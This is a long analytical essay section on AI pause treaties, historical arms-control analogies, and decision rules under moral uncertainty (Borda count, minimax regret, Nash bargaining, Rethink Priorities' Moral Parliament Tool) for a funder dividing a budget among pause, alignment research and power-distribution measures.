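History provides some evidence about who gains authority when governments agree to hold back a dangerous technology. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, examined five security arrangements, and the inspectors did not become rulers in any of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect nuclear facilities and report violations, but only the UN Security Council can respond with sanctions or force. Under the START treaties on nuclear arms, the United States and Russia inspected each other, and a joint commission decided disputes by consensus. Russia halted the inspections in 2022, and no inspectorate could make it resume them.

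This suggests a pause need not create a powerful new authority. But an agreement that gives nobody much power may fail to stop anything. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in violation of it until defectors exposed the programme. For this funder, a weaker AI treaty that added 2 points less lock-in but prevented 1 point less extinction would lower the pause's total by 0.2.

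Authority can also shift between states. Countries with advanced nuclear technology get 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board. In the *Journal of Politics* in 2015, Coe and Vaynman argued that the two superpowers colluded to make other states join and obey the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most states had to comply voluntarily, or enforcement would have been too burdensome. Data on how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join or comply matched the theory's predictions. In a review published by ISSF, a forum on international security, the historian Leopoldo Nuti objected that this account neglects the wider context, including Soviet fears of a nuclear West Germany.

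If Coe and Vaynman are right, the treaty gave two governments a good deal of control over everyone else's weapons. That is evidence for the plus sign, but not that such control is permanent. According to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), competition between great powers is now eroding the system that their cooperation supported.

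States have also been free to leave treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) reviews eight agreements on weapons and the environment, all of which allow withdrawal, typically after a notice period. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Japan gave notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships. Lock-in by treaty looks unlikely when a government can leave within a year or two.

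An AI moratorium might be harder to leave. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that could last for decades. A council led by the United States and China would govern it, and nobody could keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of the plan, but they think an unrestricted race carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Those powers have so far coexisted with elections, which is mildly reassuring, but officials have never also had AI that could replace the people who might refuse their orders.

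The end of a pause could matter as much as the pause itself. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored AI project as one condition for lifting the restrictions. Finke warns that such a project could become powerful compared with any single member state. A historical study covering only the years of restraint would miss this danger.

The danger may also grow while a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040 that preserves each country's share of strategic control. If the pause also left the overall risk of lock-in unchanged, it would score 2.7 and rank first. But computing power keeps growing in the model, so a country that cheated later in the pause could reach the frontier in less time. A long pause could therefore give a secret project a better chance of taking the lead.

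A useful study would record who could inspect, punish and grant permission before, during and after each past agreement, and compare this with similar technologies that nobody restricted. It should include scientists' self-imposed moratoria, such as the 1974 one on certain recombinant-DNA experiments, because these resemble a voluntary pause by companies more than treaties do. But there are few cases, and most of the best-documented ones concern nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI" faces significant scrutiny, and that AI governance may instead develop through many overlapping institutions. A funder at even odds would need the study to predict the sign with more than 75% reliability, which it is unlikely to do.

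The same history may be more useful for designing a pause. Finke recommends that an agreement expire after five years unless its members either extend it by two years or accept a new organisation's proposed conditions for relaxing the limits. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Terms like these limit how long anyone can hold emergency powers, but they also make it easier for a pause to end too soon. If they cut the lock-in added by the pause from 2 points to less than 1 without weakening its other effects, the pause would rank first even if it still added some lock-in.

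## What other decision rules choose, and how to divide a budget

For a funder with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the extinction, disempowerment and curtailed-potential definitions, several alternatives to expected choiceworthiness also choose alignment research, but the simplest one chooses power-distribution measures. The results vary more among rules that divide a budget. All the calculations below start from the example's original scores. On the three definitions, in the same order, a pause scores 2, 3 and 1, alignment research scores 1, 4 and 2, and power-distribution measures score −1, −1 and 3.

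### Following the most credible definition

Under My Favourite Theory, people act on whichever moral view they find most credible. This funder gives the most credence to the curtailed-potential definition, so they should choose power distribution. Gustafsson, who once defended the rule, thinks many people behave this way, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to do what their theory prescribes. The rule also needs no exchange rate between views.

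Critics usually object that following only the funder's favourite definition ignores how much is at stake, since power-distribution measures lead by less on that definition than they trail by on each of the other two. Gustafsson answers that nobody can compare those gaps without an exchange rate between the definitions, which is what's in dispute. But even without an exchange rate, this funder can see a problem, because they have a credence of 0.6 in definitions on which power-distribution measures are worse than leaving the money unspent.

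Gustafsson now rejects My Favourite Theory because of the sequences of choices he also uses against range normalization. When only two grants are on offer, the rule always follows the more credible definition, so it leads to the same avoidable loss.

The result also depends on how the funder counts definitions. Suppose they divide the 0.4 equally between a version on which permanent rule by a few is as bad as extinction and a version on which it is nine-tenths as bad. Both versions still put power distribution first, but each has a credence of only 0.2. The extinction and disempowerment definitions now tie for favourite, so the funder would no longer choose power distribution. Gustafsson would treat two versions as one theory only if the funder were certain never to face a choice on which the versions differed, and a funder who makes many grants can't be certain of that.

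My Favourite Option avoids this difficulty by choosing the option most likely to be best. The two versions both rank power distribution first, so their credences add up and it is chosen with 0.4, against 0.3 for each of the others. The funder still ends up with an option they think is probably harmful.

### Treating the definitions as voters

Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide from a research organisation that studies how to allocate charitable resources, describes several rules that treat moral views as voters. In a credence-weighted Borda count, each view gives an option one point for every option it ranks lower. The funder multiplies the points by the credence in that view and adds them up. With three interventions, the best gets 2 points, the middle one 1 and the worst 0:

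$$\begin{aligned}
\text{pause} &= 0.3 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.9 \\
\text{alignment} &= 0.3 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.3 \\
\text{power distribution} &= 0.3 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 2 = 0.8
\end{aligned}$$

Alignment research wins because it does not rank last under any definition. It also wins both head-to-head contests, by 0.7 to 0.3 against a pause and by 0.6 to 0.4 against power distribution. Power distribution loses both of its contests, which makes it a Condorcet loser in voting theory, but My Favourite Theory selects it.

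The Borda count suits a funder who can rank the outcomes but cannot say how far apart they are. Its drawback is that it counts a narrow lead as much as a wide one. If the extinction and disempowerment definitions have equal credence, power distribution wins the Borda count once the credence in curtailed potential passes 0.6. Under expected choiceworthiness on the equal-stakes scale, the threshold is 0.78.

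The count also favors whichever type of intervention has the most proposals. Suppose the funder receives three proposals for power-distribution measures, each slightly better than the next on every definition. The best of them now scores 2.8 and alignment research scores 2.5, although neither intervention has changed.

Other voting methods are less stable. In ranked-choice voting, the option with the fewest first-place votes drops out and its votes pass to each voter's next choice. Here a pause and alignment research tie for fewest, with 0.3 each. If the pause drops out, alignment research beats power distribution by 0.6 to 0.4, and if alignment research drops out, the pause wins by the same margin. The choice therefore depends on whether the funder has slightly more credence in the extinction definition or the disempowerment definition.

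In approval voting, each definition approves every option whose score under that definition meets a threshold. If the threshold is 80% of the best available score, each definition approves only its top-scoring option, and power distribution wins with 0.4. If the threshold is 65%, the disempowerment definition also approves a pause and the curtailed-potential definition also approves alignment research, which wins with 0.7.

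### Avoiding the worst mistake

A cautious funder could use minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest regret across the definitions is smallest. An option's regret on a definition is the gap between its score and the best score available on that definition.

| Definition | Pause | Alignment research | Power-distribution measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Disempowerment | 1 | 0 | 5 |
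| Curtailed potential | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Alignment research never scores more than one point below the best option, so it wins. It would also win under range normalization, where its largest regret is 0.5 and each rival's is 1.

This calculation doesn't use the credences, so someone 99% sure of the extinction definition would get the same answer as someone 99% sure of the curtailed-potential definition, which is hard to accept. Ignoring credences also lets any far-fetched view with high enough stakes rule out an option. Rethink Priorities makes this criticism of a related rule, maximin, which picks the option with the highest minimum score. In the example, maximin ranks a pause and alignment research equally, because the lowest score of each is 1.

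### Splitting the money by credence

Many people who are torn between causes would support all of them. Proportional division gives the best option under each moral view a share of the budget equal to the funder's credence in that view. The funder would put 30% into a pause, 30% into alignment research and 40% into power-distribution measures.

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend the intuition behind this in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, and point out that some large donors already seem to act on it. Open Philanthropy, which distributes the billions of dollars pledged by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, divided its resources among "worldviews", which combine moral and factual positions. Kaczmarek and colleagues think philosophers have neglected the practice, given how many lives depend on it.

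But proportional division gives no funding to an option that ranks first under none of the definitions. A funder with credences of 0.4 in the extinction definition and 0.6 in the curtailed-potential definition would give nothing to alignment research under proportional division, even though it has the highest expected choiceworthiness.

Kaczmarek and colleagues recognise the difficulty and illustrate it with a mining disaster. Ten giraffes are trapped in one shaft and twenty canaries in another, and both shafts are flooding. Using all the bricks to block one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns those in the other. Dividing the bricks between the shafts kills all the animals, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. The decision-maker gives equal credence to Peter Singer's view that a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's and Shelly Kagan's view that it counts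 a quarter as much.

| Choice | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Divide the bricks | 0 | 0 |

A literal proportional split would divide the bricks, which is the worst choice on both views. Kaczmarek and colleagues think blocking neither shaft is right. Expected choiceworthiness doesn't clearly support them. With the table's numbers, blocking the canaries' shaft scores 12.5 on average and blocking neither scores 12, but if the two views have equal ranges, blocking neither scores higher. Cases like this one therefore count against a crude split, but whether the compromise is best in expectation depends on the exchange rate between the two views.

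### Bargaining between definitions

Kaczmarek and colleagues replace the crude split with a bargain. They imagine that each moral view has a representative who owns a share of the budget equal to the credence in that view. The representatives may spend their shares separately or agree on an option they all prefer. In the mine case, a fair lottery over who decides would give Singer's representative an expected 15 and Kagan's 7.5. Blocking neither shaft gives them 16 and 8, so both accept it.

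The standard way to pick one agreement out of many comes from the mathematician John Nash. The method is to choose the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains over the fallback, which is what happens if they fail to agree. This tends to favour agreements that spread the gains. For example, gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 2 and 6 have a product of 12, although both pairs add up to 8.

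Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, adapt this to unequal credences by using each view's credence as an exponent:

$$\prod_i \left(CW_i(a) - d_i\right)^{p_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the value of the fallback on view $i$. One fallback they consider is doing nothing, which scores 0 on every definition in the example. If the funder spends a share $x$ on a pause and the rest on alignment research, the product is

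$$(1 + x)^{0.3}\,(4 - x)^{0.3}\,(2 - x)^{0.4}$$

which is largest when $x$ is about 0.06. The bargain therefore gives 6% to a pause and 94% to alignment research. Power distribution gets nothing, because moving 1% of the budget to it from alignment research would add 0.01 points on the curtailed-potential definition while costing 0.02 and 0.05 on the others.

The choice of fallback makes a large difference. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider a fallback in which every view gets the worst result available to it, and this gives the whole budget to alignment research. In the theory that Kaczmarek and colleagues propose, the fallback is the proportional 30–30–40 split, which scores 0.5, 1.7 and 2.1 on the three definitions. Extending their formula to three parties gives 83% to alignment research, 17% to power distribution and nothing to a pause. This allocation scores about 0.67, 3.17 and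 2.17, which is better for every representative. The theory therefore does not select the proportional split here, even though it was built to honour proportional division.

Bargaining has two advantages for this funder. It needs no exchange rate, because multiplying all of one definition's scores by any positive number leaves the Nash bargain unchanged, and a view with tiny credence can't dominate the result, however large its stakes. With credences of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70, range normalization put power distribution first and the equal-stakes scale put alignment research first. At those credences, the bargain gives everything to alignment research on either scale if the fallback is doing nothing. With the proportional fallback, it gives 58% to power distribution and 42% to alignment research, so the split depends on the choice of fallback, which is also arbitrary.

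Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have further doubts about the Nash rule. With constant returns, it rates giving 6% of the budget to a pause the same as a lottery with a 6% chance of giving the pause the whole budget, since both have the same expected scores on each definition. But people who want to split their donations are rarely just as happy with a lottery.

The outcome of bargaining between moral theories can also depend on whether decisions are taken together or separately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund extinction prevention or help homeless people. She finds two theories equally credible, one of which gives most weight to the donation and the other to the killing. If the theories bargain over both decisions together, each concedes the decision to which it gives less weight, so Jenny lets the two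 die and funds extinction prevention. If they bargain over the decisions separately, she should toss a coin for each.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a bargain should cover every plan the person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both questions at once, but nobody can settle the rest of their life in advance. This limit is sensible, but a foundation still wouldn't know whether to bargain over one grant or a ten-year programme. In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves the question open.

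### The Moral Parliament Tool

The choice of rule matters even more when the moral views have less in common. Rethink Priorities released the Moral Parliament Tool, an online simulation, in 2024 to show donors how much the rule matters. Users fill a parliament with delegates for different worldviews in proportion to their credence in each, then select charitable projects and a rule for allocating the money.

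Each worldview has settings for which creatures matter, how much future people count, whether preventing harm is more important than creating benefits, what makes a life or a society go well, and how much risk to accept. The settings run from 0 to 1. A Kantian, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals. Each of the 19 hypothetical projects has a profile of whom it helps and in what way, a probability of failing or backfiring, and a "scale", meaning the value it would probably create if it succeeded and everything it did counted fully. The tool combines the settings with the profiles to score every project on every worldview.

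Rethink Priorities used its 2019 survey to model the effective altruism community. About 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, so two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians, a quarter of whom cared only about reducing suffering. The delegates chose among nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risk.

| Rule | What the parliament funded |
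|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Mainly projects against catastrophic risks |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | A mixture of causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Proportional shares, with or without Nash bargaining | The widest mixture |

Bargaining changed little because the tool's delegates rarely found a deal. As a rule of thumb, Rethink Priorities expects a compromise only on a project that each side considers at least half as good as its favourite. Alignment research just meets this standard in the running example, scoring half as much as a pause on the extinction definition and two-thirds as much as power distribution on the curtailed-potential definition. Bargaining therefore helps alignment research much more than it helped any project in the simulated parliament.

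Rethink Priorities also tested the effect of changing a single factual assumption, using the Cassandra Fund, an imaginary project that raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, the project did poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting, even though its default scale is over a thousand times that of a tuberculosis project. When the team made its scale ten times larger, it won favour under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but still not under approval voting. The project's scores didn't change under worldviews on which only people alive now matter, because the extra value lay in the future.

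This change altered the Nash bargaining result, even though that result doesn't depend on the units each view uses. Multiplying all of a worldview's scores by ten doesn't affect how it compares projects, but multiplying one project's value by ten does. Bargaining may let an AI funder avoid comparing stakes across definitions, but it doesn't correct a wrong estimate of what a pause would achieve.

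The team behind the tool acknowledges that it chose the default scales partly because they gave intuitive rankings. Its members spent many hours on the settings and did not easily agree. They could make a project called Artists without Borders the top choice of nearly every worldview by raising the scale far enough. They also doubt that numerical scores adequately represent moral theories concerned mainly with what is permissible. Rethink Priorities concedes in a Manifund funding request, *moral parliament tool extensions for donor advising*, that some donors may not know how to state their credences.

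*Navigating donation dilemmas* says that users can now adapt the tool to new problems by editing a spreadsheet. An AI funder could therefore enter the three definitions and their own estimates. Rethink Priorities presents the newer applications as a proof of concept that rests on contentious assumptions, and none of its published results ranks pauses, alignment research and power-distribution measures.

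### Constant and diminishing returns

Expected choiceworthiness puts the whole budget on one option if returns are constant, meaning that the last dollar does as much good as the first. Let $s_a$ be the share of the budget that goes to option $a$. The total is then

$$\sum_a s_a\,EC(a) = 1.9\,s_{\text{pause}} + 2.3\,s_{\text{alignment}} + 0.6\,s_{\text{power}}$$

Each 1% of the budget moved from a pause to alignment research adds 0.004 points, until none of the budget is left in the pause. The proportional split of 30%, 30% and 40% scores 1.5, compared with 2.3 for alignment research alone.

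Returns usually diminish as a field grows, because the best projects get money first. By default, the Moral Parliament Tool makes a project's value proportional to the square root of its funding, so that four times the money achieves twice as much. Applied to the example, this makes the total

$$\sum_a EC(a)\sqrt{s_a}$$

The best division is the one at which an extra dollar does equally well everywhere, since otherwise the funder could gain by moving money. An extra dollar for option $a$ adds an amount proportional to $EC(a)/\sqrt{s_a}$. Setting these amounts equal makes each share proportional to the square of the option's expected choiceworthiness:

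$$s_a = \frac{EC(a)^2}{\sum_b EC(b)^2}$$

For the funder with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the squares are 3.61, 5.29 and 0.36. The table gives the resulting shares and the shares for the funder whose ranking changed with the scale.

| Credences and scale | Pause | Alignment research | Power-distribution measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, equal stakes | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.70, equal stakes | 21% | 46% | 33% |
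| 0.15, 0.15, 0.70, range | 15% | 38% | 47% |

Switching from equal stakes to range normalization reverses the second funder's top two options but moves only about 15% of the budget. If equal stakes is the correct scale, dividing the money by the range shares still achieves 98.8% of the best possible total. With constant returns, using range normalization by mistake would put everything into power distribution and lose 16%.

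With diminishing returns, a follower of My Favourite Theory who cared only about curtailed potential would still give 29% of the budget to alignment research and 7% to a pause. The proportional split reaches 88% of the best possible total for the first funder, compared with 65% under constant returns.

These shares depend on the square root, which Rethink Priorities chose partly because it keeps the mathematics manageable. If ten times the money achieved nearly eight times as much, the first funder should give 87% to alignment research, 13% to a pause and almost nothing to power distribution. The square root also makes the first few dollars in any field extremely productive, so every option with a positive total gets something. The 4% for power distribution may be only a by-product of this. The formula also assumes that an intervention's side effects diminish as fast as its benefits, but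 each additional recipient of a hazardous capability might add at least as much danger as the one before.

A donor who provides a tiny part of a field's funding hardly affects its returns, so they can treat returns as approximately constant and should usually give everything to one intervention. They shouldn't give power distribution a bonus for being a small field, since the assumed effects already include one. Splitting the budget makes more sense for a foundation large enough to use up a field's best opportunities.
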